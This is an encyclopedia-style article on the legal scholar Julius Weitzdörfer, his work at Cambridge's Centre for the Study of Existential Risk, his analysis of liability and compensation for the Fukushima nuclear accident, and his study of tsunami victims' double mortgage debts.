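# Julius Weitzdörfer on disaster law and the legal governance of catastrophic risk

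## Weitzdörfer's career and work at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

Julius Weitzdörfer is a scholar of Japanese law who studies how legal systems prevent disasters and share out the costs afterwards. He is junior professor of East Asian law at the FernUniversität in Hagen, a German distance-learning university, and an affiliate of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge. CSER works on risks that could end in human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Weitzdörfer's own research deals mainly with two legal consequences of a smaller catastrophe, the March 2011 disaster in Japan: liability for the Fukushima nuclear accident, and the debts people still owed on homes that the tsunami had destroyed.

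### Disaster law and the events of 3/11

Disaster law is the body of rules on preventing disasters, responding to them, compensating victims and rebuilding. Building codes and reactor licences help prevent disasters, and emergency powers let officials order evacuations. Afterwards, the law of damages, insurance contracts, public grants and insolvency rules determine who bears the loss. People who work in the field therefore need to know both public law, which governs what the state may and must do, and private law, which governs claims between people and companies.

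Japan had to apply nearly all of these rules at once after 11 March 2011. That afternoon, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off the north-east coast set off a tsunami that swept over coastal towns and flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The reactors had shut down automatically, but their fuel still gave off heat, and the flood knocked out the backup power for the cooling systems. Fuel in three reactors melted, radioactive material escaped, and the government ordered residents to leave the surrounding area. The earthquake, tsunami and nuclear accident are together known as 3/11. Nearly 19,000 people died, most of them in the tsunami. About 200,000 homes were lost, and more than 300,000 people became homeless.

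The victims' legal position depended on how they had been harmed. Families who fled the radiation could claim against a company, while families who lost their houses to the tsunami had nobody to sue and still owed the bank any remaining mortgage debt.

### From consumer credit to nuclear liability

Weitzdörfer took Japanese studies and journalism in Leipzig and Tokyo, then law in Hamburg and Shanghai. From 2009 to 2013 he was a research assistant at the Max Planck Institute for Comparative and International Private Law in Hamburg, which has a centre of expertise on Japan. Doctoral scholarships took him to Kyoto and Frankfurt. His doctoral thesis at the institute analysed the reform of Japanese consumer credit law and drew on 15 years of research into organised financial crime, according to the Max Planck Institute for Private Law's *Julius Weitzdörfer appointed professor at the University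 of Hagen* (2020). The University of Hamburg awarded the degree, and the thesis came out as a book in 2020.

Weitzdörfer was still writing his thesis when the Fukushima reactors failed in 2011. In FernUniversität in Hagen's *From Harvard to Hagen*, he calls the accident a turning point, after which he asked which legal frameworks could prevent a repetition and how a state can manage a disaster both effectively and fairly. He published a study of liability for the nuclear damage before the end of 2011. His years of work on Japanese consumer loans remained useful when he and the Cambridge philosopher SJ Beard later studied what happens to a mortgage when the house is gone.

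Goethe University Frankfurt lists Weitzdörfer as a former collaborator on an empirical study of disaster victims. Its profile describes research on victims' legal protection in Japan, especially under nuclear liability law, and in other countries. It also lists a special interest in regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is meant to control. Critics have often said this happened in Japan's nuclear supervision before 2011.

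By the time of that profile, he had already moved to Cambridge, where he joined the Faculty of Law as a research fellow in 2013. He later became an affiliated lecturer, as well as a fellow and director of studies in law at Darwin College, one of the university's graduate colleges. He taught and researched environmental law and global risks at Cambridge until 2019.

### The post at CSER

Weitzdörfer became a research associate at CSER in 2016. According to CSER, he worked on a project called "Responsible Innovation and Extreme Technological Risk", under the direction of the astronomer Martin Rees, one of the centre's founders. Responsible innovation means guiding a technology's development with its social effects in mind. Extreme technological risk is CSER's term for catastrophic or existential risks from technology.

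The project belonged to a larger programme, Managing Extreme Technological Risk, funded by the Templeton World Charity Foundation. The foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* lists a grant of $2,744,668 for October 2015 to September 2018, with the philosopher Huw Price as director. Price's team proposed to start with a rough model of what studying and managing such risks would require, test parts of it, and revise it based on what worked. The application mentions biotechnology, which might give very few people the power to do catastrophic harm, and artificial intelligence, which might remove that power from human control altogether.

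Weitzdörfer joined CSER in 2016, four years after Cambridge founded it but close to the start of its funded research. For its first years the centre was mostly a network. Hebden (2015), in *Playing with Technological Dominoes*, reported in April 2015 that it did not yet exist as a physical place and that an on-the-ground research programme was still being planned. Templeton funding began that October. Weitzdörfer also helped to shape the centre's public activities. CSER's *CCCR 2016* lists him as one of six organisers of its 2016 conference, which gave a day each to machine intelligence, damage to the Earth's natural systems, and bioengineering. On each day, speakers also reviewed how academics, companies and governments had dealt with that risk so far.

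That attention to the past partly explains why a specialist in Japanese law worked at CSER. Human extinction has no precedent to study, and global catastrophes have few. At Fukushima, a far smaller disaster, a licensed technology failed badly, and ministries, courts, banks and insurers had to act under rules they had drawn up beforehand. CSER's *Managing Extreme Technological Risks* set out the centre's working hypothesis that several disciplines working together, with close links to technologists and policymakers, would find things that each would miss alone. A disaster lawyer could contribute a record of how institutions behave when a supposedly remote event occurs.

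Weitzdörfer thinks other countries can learn from Japan. He told the Hagen university magazine that Japan adopts some technologies earlier than other countries, and that its long experience of typhoons and tsunamis offers lessons for the legal and financial management of extreme events, which he expects to become more frequent worldwide.

### Harvard and Hagen

In 2019 Weitzdörfer went to the Harvard Kennedy School for a year as a Stanton Nuclear Security Junior Faculty Fellow, attached to the Belfer Center's Project on Managing the Atom and its International Security Program. He studied recovery from nuclear and radiological disasters caused by accidents or terrorism. In *Julius Weitzdörfer*, a profile for the Belfer Center's newsletter, Carey reports his reasoning that "every risk has a probability side and an impact side" and that work on either one reduces the risk.

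Suppose a plant has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an accident that would cost $100 billion. The expected loss is $100 million a year. Planners who halve the cost of the aftermath reduce that loss as much as engineers who halve the chance of the accident. The aftermath includes triage, evacuation, resettlement, decontamination and return, and speed matters in each. Carey reports that each year that people could not return to their homes around Fukushima cost Japan another $10 billion. On that figure, a plan that brought residents home three years sooner would have saved $30 billion, even with no improvement in reactor safety.

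The argument has a limit when applied beyond nuclear accidents. Recovery requires survivors and working institutions, so planning for it helps with catastrophes short of extinction. It can help prevent extinction only by speeding recovery enough to keep a smaller disaster from growing.

FernUniversität in Hagen appointed Weitzdörfer junior professor from 1 September 2020, and he still held the post in 2026. The university's *Team of the Department of East Asian Law* gives his full title as Junior Professor of East Asian Law, particularly Japanese Law. He directs the department, which was called the Department of Japanese Law until February 2025, when the university renamed it to reflect new programmes on Korean and Taiwanese law. Much of his work there is unrelated to catastrophe, including study trips to Japanese courts and prisons, a partnership with a law school in Kyoto, and interviews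 about pre-trial detention in Japan.

### Joint work on existential risk

Weitzdörfer co-wrote or co-edited several publications during his time at CSER. Two of them, a 2018 classification of global catastrophic risks (risks of serious harm to humanity worldwide) and a 2021 article on corporations, directly concern law and technology. The others are more general.

*Extremes* (Needham and Weitzdörfer, 2019) grew out of a 2017 public lecture series at Darwin College, which Weitzdörfer convened with the economic historian Duncan Needham. It collects essays on subjects as varied as the 2008 financial crisis, the Syrian war, human longevity and ocean rowing. The book is not about disaster law, and Weitzdörfer's written contribution is the preface, *On the Notion of 'Extremes'*. He argues there that the word "extreme" is always relative, "tied to a particular time, place, and perspective". For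 example, 2016 was the warmest year since records began, but the world may have been about 8°C warmer than today some 55.5 million years ago. He concludes, referring to Karl Popper, that a claim that something is extreme can never be proved, only refuted by something more extreme. He adds that power affects who gets to apply the label.

This is lighthearted philosophy of science, but it bears on a practical problem in disaster planning, which is that a safety standard based on the worst recorded event is less reliable when the record is short. In an essay in the same volume, Nassim Nicholas Taleb makes the related statistical argument that forecasts based on past frequencies fail for rare events because past averages misrepresent future ones.

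A second joint project was The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA), a "living bibliography" of research relevant to existential risk. This research is scattered across climate science, biosecurity, philosophy, computer science and other fields, and nobody can read it all. Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues built the bibliography to address this problem and describe it in *Accumulating Evidence Using Crowdsourcing and Machine Learning* (2024), which first appeared in 2020. Weitzdörfer is the eighth of the paper's 24 authors and one of eight CSER researchers who each screened at least 500 publications.

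A program searches Scopus, a large database of academic publications, for phrases such as "human extinction" and "global catastrophe". Volunteers then read the titles and abstracts in random order and mark each item as relevant or irrelevant. Under the guidelines, a risk is catastrophic if it would cause roughly 10 million deaths or more, and existential if it would end the human species or bring down civilisation. A neural network is trained on four-fifths of the labelled abstracts and tested on the rest. It estimates how likely each new publication is to be relevant, and the volunteers receive the promising ones by email. At least one person must assess a publication before it enters the bibliography.

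By August 2018, 51 people had screened 10,001 publications, and at least one reader had judged 2,313 of them relevant. The network's usefulness depended on where the team set the bar. Recall is the share of truly relevant papers that the network catches, and precision is the share of its picks that really are relevant; a gain in one costs something in the other. Shackelford and colleagues tried three settings on 2,758 publications that nobody had yet read:

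| Setting | Recall | Precision | Publications left for people to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| High recall | 96% | 24% | 1,258 |
| Medium recall | 75% | 33% | 696 |
| Low recall | 50% | 50% | 243 |

At the first setting, the volunteers would skip more than half the reading and miss about one relevant paper in 25. A harder problem was that the readers disagreed. Where two or more people had assessed a publication and at least one found it relevant, agreement averaged only 56%, which suggests that researchers had not settled what the field covers. Scopus also holds few books, and Shackelford and colleagues recommended using the tool alongside bibliographies that experts compile by hand. CSER has kept the tool running, with monthly updates in *The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA)* since June 2019.

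The bibliography includes work on disaster management only if the disaster is global, and work on insurance only if it concerns global loss of life. Most legal writing on 3/11, including Weitzdörfer's, would be excluded. The rule is reasonable because a bibliography needs limits, but it leaves out the kind of regional case from which he hoped to learn.

After moving to Hagen, Weitzdörfer took part in an exercise that applied the methods of futures research to the existential risk community itself. CSER ran it in April 2022 using ParEvo, an online method in which participants write and extend one another's stories about what might happen next, so that several futures branch from one starting point. He was one of 14 co-authors who reported the results in *Exploring Futures for the Science of Global Risk* (Beard, Cooke et al., 2023). They believed it was the first time the community had applied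 such techniques to its own prospects, and concluded that the field needs ways to resolve its internal conflicts, better plans for how its research might affect the risks it studies, and a clearer idea of what would count as progress. The last conclusion is a frank admission for a field that had then had its own institutions for about a decade. Stories by a group of insiders cannot forecast anything, but they can bring out worries that a strategy document would omit.

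Weitzdörfer's teaching plans have since come to include ParEvo. He and Beard developed a course on existential risk for Hagen, with €362,000 from a German foundation for innovation in higher education. The university scheduled the first run, for up to 25 students, from 12 October 2026 to 5 February 2027. FernUniversität in Hagen's *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks to Humanity* (2026) lists pandemics, extreme warming and cooling, failures of the food supply and the political and legal governance of global risks among the course's topics. The course also covers the question of whether advanced AI could trigger or accelerate a global catastrophe, and students play governments and other actors in Intelligence Rising, a role-playing simulation of crises in AI development.

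## Who pays for the Fukushima nuclear accident

Weitzdörfer began with the claims against TEPCO in *Die Haftung für Nuklearschäden nach japanischem Atomrecht* (2011), a German-language study of liability for nuclear damage under Japanese law, which appeared in the Journal of Japanese Law while the crisis at the plant continued. He updated it in an English book chapter, *Liability for Nuclear Damages Under Japanese Law* (2013). Both works start from a 1961 statute that makes the operator of a nuclear plant liable for damage without limit. He concludes in both that the statute alone could not settle who would pay, because the damage exceeded TEPCO's assets and the cabinet answered some of the legal questions before a court could hear them.

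### The 1961 Act

The Act on Compensation for Nuclear Damage grew out of a compromise among nuclear companies, insurers, officials and legal scholars on a committee that first met in 1958. Its purposes under Article 1 are to protect victims and to help the nuclear industry develop.

Article 3 imposes strict liability, so the operator must pay for nuclear damage whether or not it was at fault. Victims still have to prove that radiation or contamination caused their loss. They can claim for injury, damaged property, and purely financial losses such as lost sales.

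Article 4 channels all liability to the operator. A firm that built a faulty reactor owes the victims nothing, and the operator can recover money from that firm only if the firm acted deliberately or had agreed by contract to share the cost. Wakabayashi explains in *Die gegenwärtige Situation der Schadensersatzhaftung bei Atomunfällen in Japan* (2021) that channelling encourages suppliers to enter the business, concentrates insurance capacity, and spares victims from having to find out whose mistake caused the accident. The nuclear lawyer Norbert Pelzer, replying to Weitzdörfer in the same journal, showed in *Die Haftung für Nuklearschäden nach japanischem Atomrecht aus internationaler Sicht* (2011) that strict liability and channelling both match the international conventions on nuclear liability, although Japan then belonged to none of them. Unlike many other countries, Japan sets no upper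 limit on what the operator owes.

Before starting a reactor, operators must also provide financial security of up to 120 billion yen per site under Articles 6 and 7. The sum was 5 billion yen in 1961. Operators usually buy private insurance, but these policies exclude earthquakes, tsunamis and volcanic eruptions, so operators must also sign an indemnity agreement with the state, which covers those events for an annual fee. Weitzdörfer argues that in economic terms the 120 billion yen works more like a floor on liability than a cap, since insurers or the state cover losses up to that amount and the operator's own money is at risk only above it. Feldman (2013), in *Fukushima*, mistakenly describes the figure as a cap.

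If the damage exceeds the security, Article 16 allows the government, with parliament's approval, to aid the operator, but does not require it to. Under Article 3, the operator owes nothing if an exceptionally grave natural disaster or social unrest caused the damage. Victims would then depend on relief measures under Article 17, with no right to any particular sum.

| Cause of the accident | First 120 billion yen | Damage above that | If the operator runs out of money |
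|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accident | Private insurers | Operator, without limit | State aid, at the government's discretion |
| Earthquake, tsunami or eruption | State, under the indemnity agreement | Operator, without limit | State aid, at the government's discretion |
| Exceptionally grave natural disaster or social unrest | State relief only | State relief only | Does not arise, as the operator owes nothing |

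### The precedent of Tokaimura

Japan had applied the Act to only one earlier accident. In 1999 an uncontrolled nuclear chain reaction at a uranium-processing plant in Tokaimura, north-east of Tokyo, killed two workers. The authorities moved 160 people out of a 350-metre zone for 25 hours and told 310,000 others to stay indoors. In the first year the operator, JCO, paid 12.68 billion yen to almost 7,000 claimants, of which its insurance covered 1 billion yen.

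Nearly all claims were handled outside court. Within three months, the prefectural government got JCO to make provisional payments covering almost half of the sums claimed. An expert group then listed eight kinds of loss that deserved compensation, from medical tests and evacuation costs to lost profits and mental suffering, and set conditions for each. JCO had dealt with 98% of claims within a year. Only 11 cases reached the courts, according to *Liability for Nuclear Damages Under Japanese Law*.

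Weitzdörfer used the Tokaimura accident both as a legal precedent and as a comparison for the scale of Fukushima. Tokaimura led to the evacuation of 160 people for about a day and a bill of more than 12 billion yen. At Fukushima, about 80,000 people had left their homes, probably for years.

### Whether the earthquake excused TEPCO

The exemption had never mattered before 2011, and lawyers disagreed about it within days of the accident. The Japanese text refers to an "abnormally" enormous natural disaster. The March earthquake was the strongest ever measured in Japan.

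Weitzdörfer examined what the drafters and early commentators had meant. Professor Wagatsuma, who chaired the drafting committee, was thinking of events at least twice as disastrous as any Japan had experienced, and beyond what seismologists could predict. Others spoke of an earthquake three times as violent as the one that struck Tokyo in 1923. An official expert group discussed that standard in 1998 and seems to have had a magnitude of about 8.6 in mind, which the 2011 earthquake clearly exceeded. TEPCO therefore had a serious argument, which it pressed into April.

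The government had already rejected an exemption for TEPCO. On 25 March 2011 the chief cabinet secretary called it "unthinkable" given the facts and social conditions, and he later added that TEPCO had known of warnings about its defences. Japanese lawyers spoke of strong political pressure on the question.

Weitzdörfer agreed with the result but not the reasoning, because "social conditions" is not a legal test. He asked what would qualify if even this earthquake did not. He proposed instead that the earthquake was exceptional, but that TEPCO's own conduct, rather than the earthquake, caused the damage in the sense of the Act. TEPCO was slow to pump in seawater for cooling and to vent the gas that later exploded. With this argument, a court could have denied TEPCO the exemption and still left a usable rule for the next case. However, late cooling mattered only because the tsunami had cut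 the power, so a court would have needed evidence that faster action could have saved the reactors.

Judges have since ordered TEPCO to pay damages in many group lawsuits, which they could not have done under the Act if the exemption had applied.

### Illness and rumours

Strict liability does little to help people who cannot prove what made them ill. Fukushima victims can easily show which plant released the radiation, but it is much harder to show that radiation, and nothing else, caused a cancer that appears years later. Weitzdörfer cites a 1991 Supreme Court decision that found no causal link between a worker's exposure at the Tsuruga nuclear plant and his skin inflammation. Victims also normally had to claim within three years of learning of the harm and who had caused it, although parliament extended this to ten years for Fukushima victims in 2013.

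TEPCO's own employees are worse off in one respect, because they must claim under labour law and state accident insurance, which pays nothing for pain and suffering. Four days after the earthquake, the government raised the emergency dose limit for male workers from 100 to 250 millisieverts. Weitzdörfer expected this to make their claims harder, since whether a dose counts as an accident at work or a normal risk of the job depends partly on the limit.

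The government set up an expert committee for residents under Article 18 of the Act, and the committee issued its first guidelines on 28 April 2011. It started from government orders, so people who lived in an evacuation zone or farmed under a sales ban qualified without having to prove individually how TEPCO had harmed them. This removed most of the difficulty of claiming for evacuation costs, lost income and distress, but it does not help someone who develops cancer decades later.

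The best-known court decision on causation concerned a 58-year-old evacuee who killed herself in July 2011 while visiting her contaminated home. The Fukushima District Court ruled in 2014 that stress from the nuclear accident accounted for 80% of the cause and ordered TEPCO to pay her family 49 million yen. TEPCO had blamed her death on earlier psychological problems, and Feldman (2015), in *Compensating the Victims of Japan's 3-11 Fukushima Disaster*, thinks the company was right to raise them. The court's percentage does take some account of them. TEPCO did not appeal, so no higher court has reviewed the reasoning.

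Rumours raised another problem of causation. Shoppers avoid food from a region near a nuclear accident even when it tests clean, and farmers lose sales. At Tokaimura such losses made up most of the money claimed. Courts had ruled inconsistently on them. In 2006 the Tokyo District Court awarded a seller of natto, a dish of fermented soybeans, compensation for part of its lost sales across the country. A few months earlier the Tokyo High Court had rejected a claim over an alleged fall in the value of nearby land. Foreign import bans made the question harder because they covered whole classes of Japanese goods, regardless of where in Japan they came from.

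The committee settled much of this for Fukushima by defining which reputational losses its guidelines cover. A business whose losses fit the definition no longer has to argue about its customers' psychology.

### Fault and the liability of the state

The courts took eleven years to decide whether the state should also pay for weak supervision. Weitzdörfer listed several possible failures by the authorities. The plant's licence required no protection from tsunamis, although a wave comparable to the one in 2011 had struck the region in 869. Seismologists had warned the government by 2009, but officials ordered no improvements. In February 2011 officials approved ten more years of operation for the oldest reactor, even though TEPCO had concealed faults in inspection and maintenance.

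Japan's State Liability Act makes the state pay when officials intentionally or negligently cause harm by acting unlawfully. In a 2004 case on mercury poisoning, the Supreme Court held that a failure to use regulatory powers can be unlawful if there was no reasonable ground for it. Weitzdörfer thought negligence could probably be shown. He thought the main obstacle was channelling, the rule in Article 4 of the nuclear compensation act that makes the operator the only party liable. On balance he concluded that claims against the state should fail, and added that victims hardly needed to claim against the state as well while it was keeping the operator solvent.

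That last point holds for compensation, but some plaintiffs wanted a public finding of misconduct. They also tried to obtain one against TEPCO by suing under ordinary negligence law as well as the 1961 Act. Every group judgment that Wakabayashi surveyed rejected the negligence claims. In 2017 the Maebashi District Court found that TEPCO had put its economic interests before safety, but it is unclear whether this finding raised the damages. Strict liability makes compensation easier to obtain, but it also gives courts less reason to decide who was to blame.

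Most Japanese scholars came to disagree with Weitzdörfer about channelling. They hold, as Wakabayashi does, that the Act shields suppliers but not the state, partly because Article 17 of the constitution guarantees compensation for unlawful acts by officials. By early 2021, seven of the district court judgments in Wakabayashi's survey had held the state liable and three had not.

The Supreme Court ended the disagreement on 17 June 2022, when it ruled on four group lawsuits with about 3,700 plaintiffs. By three votes to one, the judges held that the state was not liable. They reasoned that if the minister had ordered protection, TEPCO would probably have built a sea wall to fit its own 2008 estimate of the likely tsunami. The real wave was larger and came from another direction, so it would have flooded the plant anyway. Justice Mamoru Miura dissented, arguing that the state could also have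 required watertight buildings. The majority reached the same result as Weitzdörfer had in 2011, but relied on causation rather than channelling.

The judgment is hard on victims of weak regulation, because when a regulator never orders any protection, a court has to decide the case by guessing what an order would have achieved. In March 2023 the Sendai High Court found that the state had seriously neglected its duty, but still dismissed the claim against it because the accident might have happened anyway.

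### How public money reached the victims

TEPCO was therefore the only party legally liable, but it could not have paid the claims from its own funds. In April 2011 bank analysts estimated possible claims at up to 10 trillion yen if the crisis dragged on, and the Max Planck Society's *Legal study offers first comprehensive overview of liability issues* (2011) put them at up to 90 billion euros. The compulsory security of 120 billion yen would have covered little more than 1% of the analysts' estimate, and TEPCO's net assets before the accident, about 2.5 trillion yen, would have covered a quarter.

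Because a tsunami had caused the accident, private insurers owed nothing and the state paid the first 120 billion yen under its indemnity agreement. Parliament created a compensation fund in August 2011 to cover the rest. The state gives the fund interest-free bonds, which the fund cashes as needed. It passes the money to TEPCO, which pays the victims. TEPCO and the other nuclear operators then pay contributions to the fund over many years. In July 2012 the fund also bought 1 trillion yen of TEPCO shares and took control of the company.

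The original plan shows how slowly the money was meant to return. It gave the fund about 5 trillion yen and had TEPCO pay back between 100 and 200 billion yen a year, depending on profits, for 13 years. That comes to between 1.3 and 2.6 trillion yen, or roughly half of the total at best. The payments soon outgrew the plan:

| Date | Paid by TEPCO in compensation | Multiple of the compulsory security |
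|---|---|---|
| June 2011 | 50.3 billion yen | 0.4 |
| Early 2015 | Close to 5 trillion yen | About 40 |
| March 2020 | About 9.3 trillion yen | About 78 |

By 2025 TEPCO had paid more than 11 trillion yen in compensation. In December 2023 the government raised the ceiling on its bonds for the fund to 15.4 trillion yen, which has to cover decontamination as well as compensation.

TEPCO lost 1.25 trillion yen in the financial year that ended three weeks after the earthquake, and its share price fell by 80%. Although TEPCO's liability was unlimited, company law limits shareholders' losses to what they invested, so nothing more could be collected from them beyond that. Taxpayers bear the cost of the interest-free money and the risk that it is never repaid. Electricity customers also pay through higher prices, which Weitzdörfer expected to cost an average household several hundred yen a month.

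The government could have let TEPCO go bankrupt, as the head of the Tokyo Stock Exchange proposed in 2011. Shareholders and bondholders would then have borne more of the loss. The banks would also have lost heavily, because many of their loans to TEPCO were unsecured. Weitzdörfer takes up this point from the legal scholar Hatsuru Morita in *Liability for Nuclear Damages Under Japanese Law*. Feldman explains in political terms why the government did not do this. Without TEPCO, it would have had to run the compensation scheme itself, which many people would have seen as accepting responsibility for the accident.

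### Settlement outside court

Victims can apply for compensation directly to TEPCO, which follows the committee's guidelines, or they can go to a public mediation centre or sue. Most have gone to TEPCO, which had received almost 2.4 million claims by 2015.

Weitzdörfer saw practical advantages in compensating victims out of court under common guidelines. TEPCO began paying households provisional lump sums on 26 April 2011, less than seven weeks after the earthquake. Litigation would have taken far longer, since Fukushima Prefecture had only 157 registered lawyers for 80,000 evacuees. The guidelines also meant that people with similar losses received similar amounts. After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, by contrast, payments from BP's fund depended heavily on how well each fisherman negotiated.

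He was less happy about how the government reached its decisions. The cabinet secretary's early statement on the exemption seemed to count for more than any legal argument. The cabinet also informally pressed banks and other power companies to contribute before any law required them to. Private settlements give judges few chances to develop the law, and the government picks the members of the committee whose guidelines decide most claims. This raised a constitutional question about whether ministers or courts have the final say on what the Act means. Two years later he wrote more sharply of "notable, if not alarming" problems for the rule of law. He also cited the legal scholar Hiroshi Kabashima, who objected that the government had drawn up the compensation rules when it might itself be liable, and that several panel members had earlier received research grants from TEPCO.

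Besides these procedural objections, there were complaints about the amounts. The first lump sum was 1 million yen per household, or 750,000 yen for someone living alone, so a family of five received 200,000 yen per person. Weitzdörfer calculated that 1 million yen would barely cover the deposit, fees and first month's rent on a new flat. TEPCO's original claim form ran to 60 pages, and some evacuees refused to ask the company they blamed for money. In 2014 it emerged that officials at the mediation centre had told mediators to halve certain awards. Feldman, who documents these complaints, calls the scheme "both laudable and lamentable". He admires an organisation that could process millions of claims, but points out that the scheme excluded people harmed only by the earthquake or tsunami.

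Court awards give some indication of whether the guidelines were too low. The guidelines do not bind judges, and Wakabayashi found that courts had exceeded them, though only by modest sums, in every group judgment where plaintiffs proved a greater loss. In March 2022 the Supreme Court let several such awards against TEPCO stand. That December the committee raised its guidelines for the first time in nine years, which benefited many people who had never sued. Lawsuits by a few thousand plaintiffs thus corrected a scheme designed to keep people out of court, but this took more than a decade.

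### The 2018 reform

Parliament amended the Act in December 2018, making permanent some of the measures improvised in 2011. The main changes took effect in January 2020. Operators now have to prepare and publish a plan for handling claims before any accident happens. The state can lend them money for provisional payments, so that victims do not have to wait while politicians negotiate a rescue. Claimants who go to mediation no longer risk running out of time to sue.

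Parliament kept liability under the Act unlimited and left the compulsory security at 120 billion yen per site, which Weitzdörfer had called clearly inadequate in 2013. If the reform had required security equal to what TEPCO had paid out by March 2020, operators would have needed about 78 times as much. Private insurers do not offer cover on that scale, so after another accident of this size the state would again have to decide, at its own discretion, how much public money to provide.

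## Tsunami victims who owed money on homes they had lost

Many families who lost their houses to the tsunami still had a mortgage to repay. In their chapter *Law and Policy Responses to Disaster-Induced Financial Distress* (2019), Weitzdörfer and Beard examined how Japan dealt with these debts. They found that the government and the banks had tried many remedies, but that homeowners benefited less than companies and lenders did. They announced a longer study in the chapter and published it in March 2021 as *Double Debt Disaster*, a short book from the German Institute for Japanese Studies in Tokyo.

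### The double loan

A mortgage combines a loan with the lender's right to sell the property if the borrower stops paying. Borrowers whose houses were destroyed by the tsunami still owed their loans; Keiso Shobo's *Loans, Deposits and Personal Bankruptcy* (2026), a set of legal questions and answers for disaster victims, confirms that the duty to repay continues after a building collapses. Borrowers cannot plead force majeure, because Article 419 of the Civil Code rules out that defence for money debts. Someone who pays late because of an earthquake therefore owes default interest as well.

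People have a double loan when they still owe money on property the disaster destroyed and need a new loan to rebuild. The term also covers people the bank refuses to lend to. An applicant with an old debt and no house has little to offer as security, and age made refusal more likely. Weitzdörfer and Beard cite a couple in their sixties who lost their coffee shop in Kamaishi, on the Iwate coast. The couple needed 30 million yen to rebuild, and would first have had to pay off the loan on the old shop.

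Estimates of how many people were affected are rough. Press reports put the number of home loans in default along the coast at 8,000 to 10,000. At the national average of 2.5 people per home, that would mean 20,000 to 25,000 people, and Weitzdörfer and Beard raise the upper figure to 30,000 because rural households tend to be larger. The estimate leaves out owners who kept paying for a house they had lost, so the number of people with double loans was probably higher. In Iwate, one in five people who sought free legal advice asked about home or other loans.

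These debts also slowed the recovery of whole towns, because indebted owners hesitated to sell their land or join a move to higher ground. The law limited stays in temporary housing to two years, yet about 89,000 people in Miyagi Prefecture were still living in such housing at the end of 2013. Double loans were one cause of these long stays, along with slow planning and a shortage of public housing.

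### What the government and the banks tried

Lenders first postponed repayments, at the request of the Financial Services Agency and the governor of the Bank of Japan. Within two months, eight regional banks had granted more than 10,000 deferrals, some after a single phone call. The deferrals gave borrowers time to find work and housing, but borrowers still owed the full sum, and a deferral did not help them get a new loan.

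Companies could get their debts reduced, but homeowners could not apply. Public bodies in five prefectures, and from March 2012 a second organisation, bought companies' loans from the banks and then accepted lower repayments. The arrangement worked poorly even for companies, because rival political parties had backed the two schemes, which then competed for clients and staff.

The most promising remedy for private borrowers was a set of guidelines for voluntary debt workouts. Lawyers and banks drew up the guidelines, which took effect in August 2011. In a workout, the borrower repays part of the debt under an agreed plan and the lender gives up the rest. Borrowers could keep 5 million yen in cash, more than five times what bankruptcy law would have left them. The workout did not appear in their credit history, so they could borrow again. None of the other measures could both reduce a homeowner's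 old debt and make a new loan easier to get.

Few borrowers used the debt workout guidelines. By March 2017 they had filed 1,351 cases, compared with more than 8,000 inquiries, and by the end of 2020 the total had risen only to 1,373. Some people who inquired would not have qualified, but the banks had estimated demand at 5,000 to 6,000 cases, about four times the number filed. Weitzdörfer and Beard blame a complicated procedure and poor publicity. People in rural areas also stayed away from public seminars, apparently because they worried about how attending would look. Above all, a workout required the lender's consent, and many lenders would agree only to a new repayment schedule.

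The government also made it easier to borrow at high interest. A reform that had taken full effect only in 2010 stopped consumer finance companies, which could charge up to 20% a year, from lending people more than they could repay from their income. Less than three weeks after the earthquake, politicians from the governing Democratic Party pressed for exceptions for disaster victims, and the Financial Services Agency then relaxed the rules without the usual public consultation. Victims needed credit, and even the bar federation had asked for a way for indebted households to borrow more. But loans for houses and vehicles had always been exempt from the checks, so Weitzdörfer and Beard doubt that the change was meant for people with double loans. The agency withdrew the change on 31 March 2012.

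Housing grants were more useful but small. A household whose home was completely destroyed received 1 million yen, plus 2 million if it bought or built a new one, 1 million if it repaired the old one, or half a million if it rented. Households that rented got at most half as much as those that bought, although they were often poorer. Owners who joined a group move to safer land could recover 75% to 85% of their property's former value, but lost the repair grant. Valuations also varied. During fieldwork in 2016, Weitzdörfer and Beard met a family of five in Yuriage whose property the municipality had bought for a seventh of its original value, because it had set the price after rezoning the area.

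By March 2012 the government had put 191 billion yen into ten regional lenders to offset their losses. This helped borrowers indirectly, since a failed bank cannot finance rebuilding, but it did not reduce anyone's mortgage. That is about 19 million yen for each of 10,000 defaulted home loans, though the comparison is imperfect because a government can hope to recover capital it puts into a bank, but not a debt it pays off for a family.

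### One household's debts

A hypothetical household illustrates how much these measures helped. It owes 17 million yen on a house the tsunami destroyed and still owns the land. A new house there costs 30 million yen, the top of the range Weitzdörfer and Beard give for the region. After receiving 3 million yen in grants, the household has to borrow 27 million, which brings its total debt to 44 million yen.

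The terms of a workout depend on the case. In an example from the Financial Services Agency's *On the Guidelines for Debt Workouts by Victims of Natural Disasters*, which describes a later version of the guidelines, a borrower who owes 17 million yen repays 7 million and the lender forgives 10 million. The table applies those terms to the invented household.

Earthquake insurance, which also covers tsunamis, would have helped as well, but owners can insure only 30% to 50% of a property's value. If the old house was worth 20 million yen, the household could have received at most 10 million. The mortgage lender also has a prior claim on that money and, under the Civil Code, can seize it in place of the lost building unless the owner collects it first.

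| What the household receives | Old mortgage (million yen) | New loan needed (million yen) | Total debt (million yen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants only | 17 | 27 | 44 |
| Grants and a deferral | 17, payable later | 27 | 44 |
| Grants and a workout | 7 | 27 | 34 |
| Grants and insurance, with the payout going to the lender | 7 | 27 | 34 |
| Grants and insurance, with the household keeping the payout | 17 | 17 | 34 |

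The last two rows give the same total, but the household's prospects differ. If the household keeps the payout, it has 10 million yen and needs a much smaller new loan. If the lender takes the payout, the household owes less on the old house but still has to persuade a bank to lend it 27 million yen. Owners who knew the lender could take the payout had less reason to buy insurance, and in Miyagi only about a third had bought it.

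### Why the state should help

Weitzdörfer and Beard distinguish three reasons for relief, which they call framings. On the distributive framing, victims are among the worst off in society, and the state owes them help out of benevolence and a concern for equity. On the rectificatory framing, the state harmed victims through its own failures, such as weak coastal zoning or slow reconstruction, and must make up for the harm. On the precautionary framing, the natural disaster was followed by a second disaster of bankruptcies, homelessness and stalled rebuilding, which the state should prevent for the same reason that it builds sea walls.

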